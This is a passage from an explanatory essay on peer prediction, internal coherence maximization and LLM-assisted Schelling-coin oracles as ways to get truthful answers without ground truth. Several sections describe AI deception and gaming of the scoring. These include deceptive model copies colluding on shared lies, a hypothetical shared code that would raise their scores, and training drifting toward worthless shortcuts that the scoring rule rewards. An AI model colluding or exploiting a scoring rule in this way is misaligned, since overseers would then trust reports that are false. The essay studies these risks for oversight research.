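+ a₂ · I(own reports; peer's style signal | length)
+ a₃ · I(own reports; peer's quality signal | length and style)

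The bar means "given what is already known about". The operator sets the rates a₁, a₂ and a₃, and can make the rate for length almost zero.

Kong and Schoenebeck's worked example shows how unequal these rates may have to be. Half of the essays are long, and length is unrelated to quality, but everyone observes it without error, so it carries 0.693 nats of information, or one bit. A careful reading of the essay adds only 0.0115 nats to what length and style already reveal. A reporter who checks only the style still gets 0.0041 of that, because good essays tend to be well written. To make careful reading worthwhile for the graders who find it easiest, the operator has to set the rate for quality at about 424 and the rate for style at 0.56. At a rate of 424, small errors in estimating the information will cause large errors in pay.

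The scheme also assumes that careful reporters know what careless ones would say. This seems plausible for copies of one model, since a copy that reasons at length can probably guess its own snap answer. A bigger difficulty is that the operator can discount a signal that takes little effort only if reporters supply it separately. Length and style are easy to name, but copies may also share a habit, arising from how the model processes text, that neither they nor the operator can describe. The scheme would then pay for that habit at the top rate, as if it were expertise.

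### Four copies of Llama and a very small expert

Language models don't spend money, but a developer can use a payment rule to produce a score and then train a model to give answers that score well. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did this with peer prediction. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Each takes a turn as the source, whose answer receives the score, while another participant is the target. A separate model, which they call the expert, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's:

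score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the source scores log 10, or 2.3. Its total is the sum of these scores over all the targets and experts. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, the average score equals the mutual information between the two answers.

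The expert doesn't have to know the right answer to predict the target's. Qiu and colleagues show it three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so that it can learn how the target tends to respond. They then give it the new question and measure the probability it assigns to the target's complete text, which includes the reasoning and is typically 300 to 1,000 words long.

The expert's input includes the question in both cases, which gives some protection against rewarding worthless features. If copies said "yes" to every question with an even number of letters, an expert that had learned the pattern could predict the target without help, and the source would earn nothing. But a small expert might not have learned it, and the source's answer would then improve the prediction just as real knowledge would.

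Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems, one of them for the case where all participants and experts have a common prior. In that case, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. The proof covers only lies that a participant could work out from its honest answer. Such lies can't make the target easier to predict. The proof doesn't cover a group that bases its answers on something else in the question, as the letter counters do.

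The other theorem lets priors differ, provided that each participant and expert draws its prior independently from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability 1 − δ, in the sense that nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by lying alone. For this, the number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least:

(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) · log( (I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ )

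Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be related, and L₀ limits how far two priors can disagree. With I₀ and L₀ both equal to 1, four possible answers, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. Smaller groups may also work, because the theorem proves only that these numbers are sufficient.

The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants and SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller, as the expert. The researchers told one of the four participants to deceive. The 37,079 questions came from standard tests in 85 subjects, changed where necessary to require a free-form answer.

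First the researchers made the model untruthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. They used the answer keys only to measure the result. The peer-prediction training restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on scores from a judge model, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

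This result is impressive for such a small expert, but the theorems explain less of it than they may seem to. They are about average scores, while the training used only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. Zhang and colleagues show that honesty may no longer be the best strategy when rewards don't rise in proportion to the score. Because three of the four copies were honest, a method that favoured answers resembling the others' might also have done well.

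Other tests measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with an expert more than a hundred times smaller than the participants. Qiu and colleagues compare a small expert to a juror who can't work out the case alone. Such a juror has to rely on testimony, so how well they judge depends heavily on whether the witness is honest.

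Scores could be misleading when the expert was larger. The correlation between an individual answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of seven billion, so with the larger expert, higher-scoring answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. An ordinary judge with seven billion parameters reached a correlation of 0.24. The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

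### When the copies lie together

Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover collusion, but they ran some initial tests of it. They again used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and told one, two or three of them to deceive.

| Deceptive copies out of four | Expert with 7 billion parameters (Mistral-7B) | Expert with 360 million parameters (SmolLM-360M) |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest copies score higher | Honest copies score higher |
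| Two | Deceptive copies score higher | Honest copies score higher |
| Three | Deceptive copies score higher | Mixed results |

The larger expert's results are roughly what the formula would lead us to expect. By Bayes' rule, the score between participants A and B is also equal to:

log( Pr(A's answer and B's answer) / (Pr(A's answer) · Pr(B's answer)) )

If the expert's probabilities are consistent, an honest copy and a deceptive one gain equally from each other, whichever is the source. The difference between their total scores then depends mainly on how well each predicts the other participants. Three deceivers that tell similar lies raise each other's scores, while a lone honest copy has no similar report to raise its own.

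The small expert's better results probably depend on its probabilities being inconsistent. An honest answer may help a weak model predict a lie more than the lie helps it predict the honest answer. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. This effect could be real and useful, but the theorems don't guarantee it, because they assume an expert with consistent probabilities.

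With the small expert, the researchers also compared each copy's score with the score it would have received if it had switched between honesty and deception while the other three kept their answers. Honesty scored higher overall in every group, even when the other copies were mostly deceptive, so a single copy in a dishonest group would usually have gained by telling the truth.

The deceivers in these tests did not coordinate, however. Each was told to give a false but convincing answer and made up its own. Copies of one model may often think of the same falsehood, but a shared code would make their answers much easier to predict from one another. The tests did not include such a code, so they probably understate what a colluding group could earn.

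Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method rewards only resemblance to a majority of similar models. They used one honest and one deceptive version each of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, so neither side had a majority and no two models on the same side came from the same family. Small experts still separated honest answers from deceptive ones better than large experts did. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without any instruction to deceive.

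This is good evidence that the method can work without an honest majority. It is weaker evidence that resemblance between models plays no part, because honest models from different families still resemble each other when they answer correctly, while wrong answers can differ in many ways. This resemblance usually helps the method. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, and on such questions the method would give high scores to honest answers that are similar but wrong.

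### What changes when the reporters are copies

Copies easily satisfy the common-prior assumption, which caused Miller and colleagues the most trouble. They have the same beliefs before they see a question, and the operator can find out what those beliefs are by running another copy. The expert can also be a copy. Qiu and colleagues tried this with six models, each time using the same model as the honest participant, the deceptive participant and the expert. The honest participant scored higher than the deceptive one on 53% to 74% of questions, depending on the model. When SmolLM-360M was the expert for the five larger models, the range was about 65% to 80%. Sharing a prior with the participants therefore gave the expert no obvious advantage.

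The guarantee against lying is much less useful with copies, because it covers only one reporter deviating at a time. Training changes the parameters that all the copies share, so a shortcut that becomes more likely in one becomes more likely in all. The relevant comparison is then between behaviours that all the copies adopt, and in the essay example counting letters earns the most. The shortcut would still have to get started, and while nearly all the answers are honest, training would discourage an occasional answer based on letters because it earns nothing. The risk is greater if the copies already share a slight habit, because answers that follow it would help predict each other from the start.

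The training experiment could not show whether this happens. Qiu and colleagues collected and scored all the answers before training and did not score new ones as the model changed, so the model could not learn by trial and error what else its copies would reward. The researchers take the result as a sign that peer prediction withstands the pressure of training, but one round on a fixed set of answers is fairly mild pressure.

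Adding copies doesn't help with differing priors either, because the theorem that covers them needs many independent draws from a population, and a thousand copies of one model share one prior. Fine-tunes of one base model vary more, but they aren't independent draws. Neither theorem strictly applies to the training experiment, because the Llama copies had a different prior from the SmolLM expert and the four copies were not independent draws. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on its test results.

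It also depends on choosing the right expert, since the wrong one can reverse the scores. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers. An operator who has such a set could use it for spot checks instead, as Gao and colleagues proposed. Spot checks suit copies because a worthless shortcut earns nothing on a checked question, however many copies take it. But the copies must not be able to tell which questions the operator will check, and those questions must resemble the ones that nobody can check.

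## Labels chosen because one model finds them consistent

Peer prediction needs at least two reporters. A related method uses only one model. It compares the model's answers to many different questions and searches for the set of answers that fits together best. In effect, the answers take the place of the reporters, and an answer counts as better supported when it is easy to predict from the others.

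Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call this method internal coherence maximization (ICM). They want to train models for tasks that people can't grade reliably. They assume that a base model has learned concepts such as mathematical correctness and helpfulness from its training text, so they have it produce its own training labels.

### How the search works

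Each item is a question with a claim about it, for instance that a proposed solution is correct, and the label is "true" or "false". The main part of the score is:

mutual predictability = Σ log Pr(label i | item i, all other items with their labels)

To calculate one term, a program puts all the other labelled items into the prompt and reads the probability the model gives the remaining label. If 100 labels follow a pattern that lets the model predict each one with 85% confidence, they score 100 × log 0.85, or −16. If the model can only guess, giving each label a probability of 50%, they score −69.

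Calling everything "true" would score better still, because a model that has just seen 99 "true" labels expects another. Wen and colleagues therefore add simple rules of logic. Two different answers to one sum can't both be true, and if A is better than B, then B is not better than A. The full score is:

score = α · mutual predictability − number of contradictions

They usually set α to 50. The count includes each contradictory pair twice, but raising the model's confidence in one label from 80% to a little over 83% would still offset the penalty for one pair. This may be why they found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, and why the search also repairs them directly.

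A thousand items allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of labels, far too many to try, so the program builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to about eight items.
2. It picks another item and adds the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two items and keeps the pair with the best score.
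4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), and then returns to step 2.

T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. At the first step, the program keeps 61% of changes that lower the score by five points, but by the thousandth step it keeps only 2%. It can therefore recover from a bad start and later settle on a set of labels. Starting from labels that were all wrong reduced the final accuracy only moderately.

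### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on labels from different sources and tested them on new items.

| Source of the training labels | School mathematics | Common misconceptions | Helpful and harmless answers | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
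| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |

The last task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. People were only 60% accurate, so here ICM elicited an ability that training on human labels could not have produced.

The researchers also trained a reward model on ICM labels. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and they used this one to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another Claude model scored the assistants, so this result depends on a related model's judgement. When the researchers tested the two reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the one trained on ICM labels.

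Wen and colleagues write that the results at first seemed too good to be true, and that they reran the method on files without the correct labels to rule out a leak. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found a subtler leak in the test of misconceptions, where the consistency rule grouped answers by whether they had the same label in the answer key. For a question about Europe's largest city that isn't a seat of government, the rule in effect revealed that several contradictory answers were either all true or all false. Contradictory answers can't all be true, so the model could infer that these were all false.

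Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness data, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 items. Much simpler methods came close to the published results. On mathematics and helpfulness, fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, with the contradictions removed, nearly matched them. So these tests are probably too easy to show what the search for coherence adds.

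Better evidence that coherence itself matters comes from a test in which Wen and colleagues randomly altered the ICM labels while keeping the same overall accuracy. Models learned less from the altered labels. Random mistakes make a rule harder to learn, but a model can learn a rule from mistakes that follow it. Consistent labels therefore help when the rule is nearly right, but if it is wrong, the model learns the wrong rule well.

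### Whatever the model notices first

The score rewards any distinction that the model can recognise and apply consistently, whether or not it separates true claims from false ones. The labels therefore tend to follow whichever distinction is most salient to the model.

Wen and colleagues designed a case in which ICM had to fail. They imagined a reader who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. Then they asked Llama which poem was better, counting the sun poem as correct. ICM did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because the question gave no hint of the preference. But the score might not have revealed the failure, since the labels may have agreed very well with each other about some other quality of the poems.

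A commenter on the forum post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models* tried the method on everyday moral dilemmas. The resulting labels separated restraint from assertiveness. The commenter compared this to principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the direction in which data vary most.

The problem is older than ICM. An earlier method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe on the model's internal activity. The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the answer "yes" to a question is right and p⁻ that "no" is right, and training minimises:

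loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second penalizes it for being unsure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize both terms by tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h then makes both terms zero.

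They showed that this happens in practice by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to distinguish the two words, and their accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as the answer to this problem. It rules out features that the model can't use to predict labels, but a planted word is very easy to use. Suppose the model predicts labels based on correctness with 85% confidence and labels based on the planted word with 99%. Over 100 items, the total log-probability is about −16 for correctness and −1 for the planted word, so the planted word scores higher. The consistency rules may not help either, because labels that follow a character who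 endorses only one of two answers never contradict each other.

This is much like a focal point, where people who want to match each other choose whatever stands out. But unlike Schelling's strangers in New York, who think about each other, the reporters here aren't trying to match. The program keeps the labels that the model can easily predict, so asking the model to ignore what others might say would change nothing. Adding more questions doesn't add an independent source of evidence either, since the same model makes every prediction.

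### The stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on harder data. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapping, in which the model labels some items and then labels them again with the first labels as examples. Bootstrapping is faster because ICM rechecks all the old labels each time it adds a new one, and Shrivastava and colleagues had found the two methods' labels about equally accurate. They also tested several kinds of probe, including one trained on the easy task of judging which of two numbers is larger, where the answers are known.

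In the main test, a small Llama model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added distractions unrelated to correctness. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. A method that is normally right 80% of the time would lose ten points if it chose the professor's answer regardless of correctness on a third of the problems. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense lowered it by less than two. The researchers suggest that agreement with a professor is more salient to the model, which fits the results, though they had no separate measure of salience.

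Naturally occurring distractions did more harm. On statements by politicians, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy, even though the prompt clearly specified factual correctness.

Another challenge was unbalanced data. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will have thousands of harmless examples and perhaps no malicious ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, none of the methods that learned from them ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one more than 75% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The probe trained on comparing numbers did so 87% of the time with a large Llama model but only 67% with a small one. In mathematics, some probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but worse when every one was right.

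The last challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions scores in the middle. If Vₘ and Vₚ are the variances of its scores on mathematics and politics, and d is the difference between the two averages, then:

relative confidence = ½Vₘ / (½Vₘ + ½Vₚ + ¼d²)

This is 50% if the method treats both kinds of item alike and approaches 100% if it is confident only about mathematics. No method that worked without the correct labels reached 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, which would look consistent to someone who saw only the labels.

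Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by combining many probes, in case at least some of them had detected the truth. In one version, the program kept a new probe's answers if they agreed with the existing group's on more than half the items, and reversed them otherwise. But all the probes read the same model's activity, so a feature that dominates it can influence most of them at once. The researchers also hoped to combine unsupervised training with the easy task, so that the known answers would rule out irrelevant features.

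Both sometimes helped. Only combinations of probes based on principal components followed factual accuracy more than politics on the politicians' statements. They failed on a similar test with online comments, where the prompt was about sexual content but the labels followed general toxicity at least as closely. No method did well on all three challenges.

### Coherence as a goal in itself

If coherence is indifferent to truth, it is puzzling that ICM works as often as it does. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer an explanation. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of its joint probability under the model:

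coherence = Σ log₂ Pr(answer n | answers 1 to n−1)

With the sign reversed, this is roughly the number of bits needed to write the answers down, so the most coherent set also compresses best. In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people choose that pair, so the most coherent answer is mayonnaise on both.

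ICM differs in predicting each answer from all the others, not only from the earlier ones. Suppose that only 1% of people use mayonnaise on both foods, and that nobody uses it on just one. The mayonnaise pair then has a coherence of −6.6, against −2.0 for mustard and ketchup. But each mayonnaise answer still predicts the other with certainty, so the pair gets a perfect mutual predictability score of zero. A closed set of beliefs that support one another can therefore get the best score even if the model assigns the whole set a low probability. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about circular justification.

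Qiu, Ismail and colleagues prove that coherence limits how misleading a set of labelled examples can be. With N such examples, the gap between a set of answers' accuracy on them and its accuracy overall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most:

√[(−2 · coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

For answers that take 100 bits to write down and a δ of 5%, the gap is at most 32 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 10 points with 10,000. Without any labelled examples, the formula gives no guarantee. The researchers argue that the model's original training text serves as the labels, and that the best model is the one closest to the process that generates the true answers. They prove only that such a model gives the best worst-case guarantee of a certain kind, and their case for optimising coherence alone is a conjecture.

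They also consider the objection that the method might settle on a coherent conspiracy theory. They reply that a theory that contradicts the training text will have low coherence from the start. That is reasonable for most conspiracy theories, but the method could still settle on a mistake that the training text repeats. Shrivastava and colleagues warn about this kind of salient but false human belief.

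Pursuing coherence can also go too far. When Qiu, Ismail and colleagues had a small Llama model repeatedly revise its answers to 100 mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 46%. Part of that gap is the luck of picking the best of 40 rounds, but the researchers also saw runs collapse onto a narrow set of answers, and they recommend stopping early. Deciding when to stop requires at least a few known correct answers.

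A few correct answers can also change which coherent set the search finds. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict how people in 13 countries answer survey questions. Examples with ICM labels worked as well as examples with real survey answers (71.7% against 71.2%), but results were poor for a few countries, including Nigeria. The researchers then supplied four real answers for Nigeria, on the questions where the model was least certain. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. These figures come from a single random seed, so luck may have played a part. The coherence score fell as accuracy rose, so maximizing coherence had favored the less accurate labels.

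## Schelling-coin oracles whose voters run language models

The search for coherent labels can end at a focal point even though nobody in it is trying to match anybody else. In a Schelling-coin oracle, voters do try to match each other, because they are paid for siding with the majority on a factual question. A lot of money depends on such votes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading volume of disputed events on Polymarket, a website where people bet on the news, at $972 million.

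These voters are free to ask a language model how to vote. If most of them ask the same model, each voter should expect the others to give its answer, and will be paid for giving that answer too, whether or not it is true.

### The oracle problem

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program on it that moves money when certain conditions hold. A contract could pay an insurance claim when a flight is late, but it can't look up the flight. Every computer in the network has to run the program and get the same result, and a website might give different answers at different times. Something else, called an oracle, has to supply the fact. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (Beniiche, 2020) describes several kinds, including programs that read websites, physical sensors, human experts, and groups in which, say, five oracles out of seven must agree. The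 usual reason for using a group is that a single oracle can fail or cheat.

Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, proposed a group with no trusted members. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, used the dollar price of ether, Ethereum's currency, as the example:

1. Each voter submits a hash of the price, which is a code that anyone can calculate from the price but that doesn't itself show it. (Later systems mix in a secret random number, because otherwise people could try out every likely price.)
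2. Once the hashes are in, the voters reveal their prices, and the program checks each one against its hash.
3. The program sorts the prices and pays the same reward to everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Buterin expects people to report the real price because the truth is perhaps the strongest focal point. He compares the scheme to questioning suspects in separate rooms, whose stories match more easily if they tell the truth than if they all have to invent the same lie.

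Copies of one model make this comparison unreliable. They can give the same false answer without communicating, because they have the same parameters.

### Stakes, disputes and appeals

Polymarket's *Resolution* explains that the site settles its markets through UMA, an oracle that holds a vote only when somebody objects. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond. If nobody disputes the answer within a set period, it stands. A challenger has to put down a bond too, and whoever turns out to be wrong loses theirs. According to UMA, 99.8% of requests end without a vote. (Polymarket's page says that anyone can propose an answer, while The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports a restriction to approved proposers. Disputed answers go to a vote in either case.)

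The voters are people who have staked UMA's tokens, which means locking them up as a deposit. They have 24 hours to submit hashed votes and another 24 to reveal them. Votes count in proportion to stake, and an answer wins only if at least 65% of all staked tokens back it. Otherwise the question moves to another round. UMA's *DVM 2.0* gives the penalty at the system's launch in 2023: anyone who votes for the losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of their stake. The winners share this money. If a share s of the stake backs the winning answer, each winner gains:

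gain = 0.1% · (1 − s)/s of their own stake

With 80% of the stake on the winning side, that is 0.025%, a quarter of what a loser pays.

Kleros works more like a court. According to *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), Kleros draws jurors at random, favouring those with larger stakes. Jurors who vote with the outcome earn fees and a share of the other jurors' stakes. Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one juror, so a jury of three grows to seven, then 15, then 31. Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. Schuh's Accord is a similar system for another blockchain, Solana.

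Some disputes are about the meaning of a word. In 2025, Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and UMA's voters decided that this was not a suit. In June 2026, a market on a peace deal with Iran depended on what "permanent" meant (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The truth is a weak focal point for questions like these, so voters have more reason to guess what the others will say.

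### A voter who knows better

Suppose that most of the stake belongs to people who ask one model and vote as it answers. Another voter has read the documents and is 90% sure that the right answer is "no". But this voter has also tried the model, which keeps answering "yes", and is therefore 95% sure that the majority will vote "yes". (Both beliefs can be true together only if the voter thinks there is at least an 85% chance that the majority will be wrong.)

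Let q be the chance that the majority votes "yes". A voter gains G by siding with the majority and loses L by opposing it. If the voter's own stake is too small to change the result, then:

expected payoff of voting "yes" = qG − (1−q)L

expected payoff of voting "no" = (1−q)G − qL

The table applies this to three payment rules. Buterin used the rule without a penalty in a later article. The UMA example assumes that 80% of the stake is on the winning side.

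| Payment rule | Honest vote ("no") | Vote with the model ("yes") |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 for matching the majority, otherwise nothing | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Gain 1 for matching, lose 1 otherwise | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| UMA's penalty, with 10,000 tokens staked | −9.4 tokens | 1.9 tokens |

Voting honestly does worse under all three rules, by (2q − 1)(G + L). The formula doesn't include the voter's 90% confidence in "no", so being completely certain would not help.

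A small holder who cares about the oracle's reputation can't protect it by voting honestly, because the majority votes "yes" anyway. UMA argues that the token would lose much of its value if its voters approved a falsehood, and stakers have to wait a week to withdraw. A 1% fall in the price would cost a holder of 10,000 tokens the equivalent of 100 tokens, far more than the 11 or so that an honest vote costs. But the holder would bear that loss either way, and an honest vote would add the 11 tokens to it.

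Larger deposits make it more expensive to disagree with a majority that is honestly mistaken, although *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) presents them as a defence against bribery. The paper describes an attacker who promises slightly more than the normal reward to everyone who votes "yes", payable only if "yes" loses. Voting "yes" then pays better whatever the others do, so everyone votes "yes" and the attacker owes nothing. If voters have a large deposit to lose, the attacker has to promise much more to outweigh that risk. But a shared model can create a mistaken majority without an attacker or a bribe, and a larger deposit then increases L, the loss from voting against that majority.

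One way to make honesty pay is to check some of the answers, as Gao and colleagues proposed for student graders. Suppose a trusted investigator settles a random share a of all disputes, and in those cases the voters earn 1 for matching the investigator instead of the majority. If the investigator is always right, our voter does better by voting "no" when:

0.8a > 0.9(1 − a)

This requires an investigation of about 53% of disputes. If the reward in investigated cases is ten times as large, about 10% is enough.

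### Why secrecy and appeals do not help

UMA uses secret votes to stop lazy voters from copying others and dishonest voters from coordinating. People who run the same model submit hashes of their votes without copying or contacting each other, but the votes still match when everyone reveals them.

Wen, Zhou and Huang put 259 disputed Polymarket events to five models with web access, three times each. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96.1% of events, so any two of its runs agreed about 97% of the time. A voter could therefore usually predict another Qwen user's secret vote by running Qwen once. GPT-4o gave three matching answers on only 64% of events. Real votes might match less often than these runs, because voters would word their questions differently, which the experiment did not test, and some would use other models. However, models from different companies share many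 default answers.

Appeals are meant to correct bad verdicts by adding jurors. Schuh calculates the effect with Condorcet's formula, which assumes that jurors err independently. If each juror is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 57% of the time with three jurors and 71% with 31. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, going from three jurors to 31 lowers the majority's accuracy from 35% to 13%.

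When all the jurors run one model, the jury's accuracy depends on how often the model answers the particular case correctly. If it does so in one run out of 20, a jury of three reaches the right verdict 0.7% of the time. An appeal to a jury of seven lowers that to about 0.02% and makes the wrong verdict look more secure.

In Accord, every juror's pay depends on the final ruling, so even first-round jurors should vote for whatever they expect the largest panel to decide in the last appeal. That works well if the largest panel is the most careful. But if its members would just run the model again, first-round jurors do best to run it too.

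The losing side may not appeal. With Accord's example fee of $5 per juror, the three possible appeals require advance payments of $75, $155 and $315, part of which is a refundable bond. In Schuh's example, where a client and a developer are fighting over $2,000, a losing developer who expects jurors to use the same model at every stage would have little reason to pay for an appeal, because they would expect the same answer.

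An appeal can still help if it changes what the jurors know. Accord lets the parties submit new evidence with each appeal, and a missing document may be enough to correct the model's answer. Accord can also restrict a jury to people with a particular qualification. A licensed dentist who examines the X-rays can form a judgment separate from the model's, but may not do so after uploading them to the same model as everyone else.

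### Three models and 1,189 settled markets

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether three different models could settle markets better than one. The test used 1,189 yes/no markets that closed in May 2025 or later on Kalshi, an American betting exchange whose staff decide the outcomes. The models were GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, although Kota's results tables call the OpenAI model GPT-4o.

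| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' stated confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote settled 12 more questions correctly than DeepSeek did alone. Kota calls this improvement significant, but the paper's tests compare the panel's methods with each other, not with DeepSeek. Three independent models with the same accuracy would have reached about 91%. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so the three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time.

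Some of this correlation probably comes from the shared evidence. For each question, a search engine found up to ten sources, and all three models read the same ones. Kota kept the sources the same to isolate differences in how the models reason. But this puts the models in the position of Dietrich and List's jurors, who all hear the same misleading testimony.

Kota's examples show how this happens. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but this was not in any of the ten sources, and all three models answered "no". Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level during 2025. The index did, but the sources contained only old forecasts, and the models treated the lack of later figures as evidence that it had not.

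Kota blames a third mistake on the models' shared judgement. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion. All three models identified this but answered "no" because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. The mistake does look like shared caution, but one article about the signing might have prevented it, so it isn't very clear whether bad evidence or bad judgement was the cause.

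An experiment could separate the effect of the models from the effect of shared sources by letting each model do its own search, or by giving copies of one model different sources. Without such an experiment, Kota's correlations measure how strongly this panel's errors coincided, but not how much of that came from the models. Real voters might not be much more independent, since many would probably read the same top search results.

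### The debate that changed very little

In the debate version, each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning and answered again. Kota attributes the low score to confident but mistaken models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

Kota's counts don't support this. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasoning. Of those changes, 45 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 43 did the reverse, a net loss of two correct answers. Given the final scores, the models must already have been about six percentage points less accurate than in the other version before they read each other's reasoning. The first round was supposed to be the same in both versions, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The 76% figure is therefore poor evidence that debate does harm, though the near-even split of the changes suggests that debate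 didn't help either.

### When to ask a person

Kota's more useful result is a rule for deciding which questions a panel can settle by itself. The program accepts an answer if all three models agree and their average stated confidence is above 0.91, the median for these questions. It sends everything else to a person.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
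| Two against one | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

The rule would settle 47% of the questions with 97.87% accuracy. Kota concludes that agreement is the best single sign of a correct answer, and split votes were indeed not much more accurate than a coin toss. But a rule that flagged only split votes would have missed 114 of the majority vote's 203 errors, because all three models agreed on those answers. The confidence threshold catches 102 of the 114. Without the agreement requirement, the threshold would have settled 51% of the questions with about 95% accuracy.

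People would still have to handle 626 questions, and the panel's vote was already right on about 69% of them. The rule also needs a test on new questions, because Kota chose the threshold and measured the rule's accuracy on the same ones. It still accepts 12 wrong answers on which the panel was confident and unanimous, or about one in 47 of the accepted answers. That error rate might be fine for small bets, but somebody should probably check the answer anyway for a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

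The subject of a question helps to show how risky it is. Sports questions tend to be safer because final scores are easy to find and hard to misread. Kota's weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58.0% of questions about companies. Kota also describes a trial by Chainlink Labs, whose network supplies data to blockchains, in which a system built on a single model was right on 99.7% of sports questions and 84.3% of political ones.

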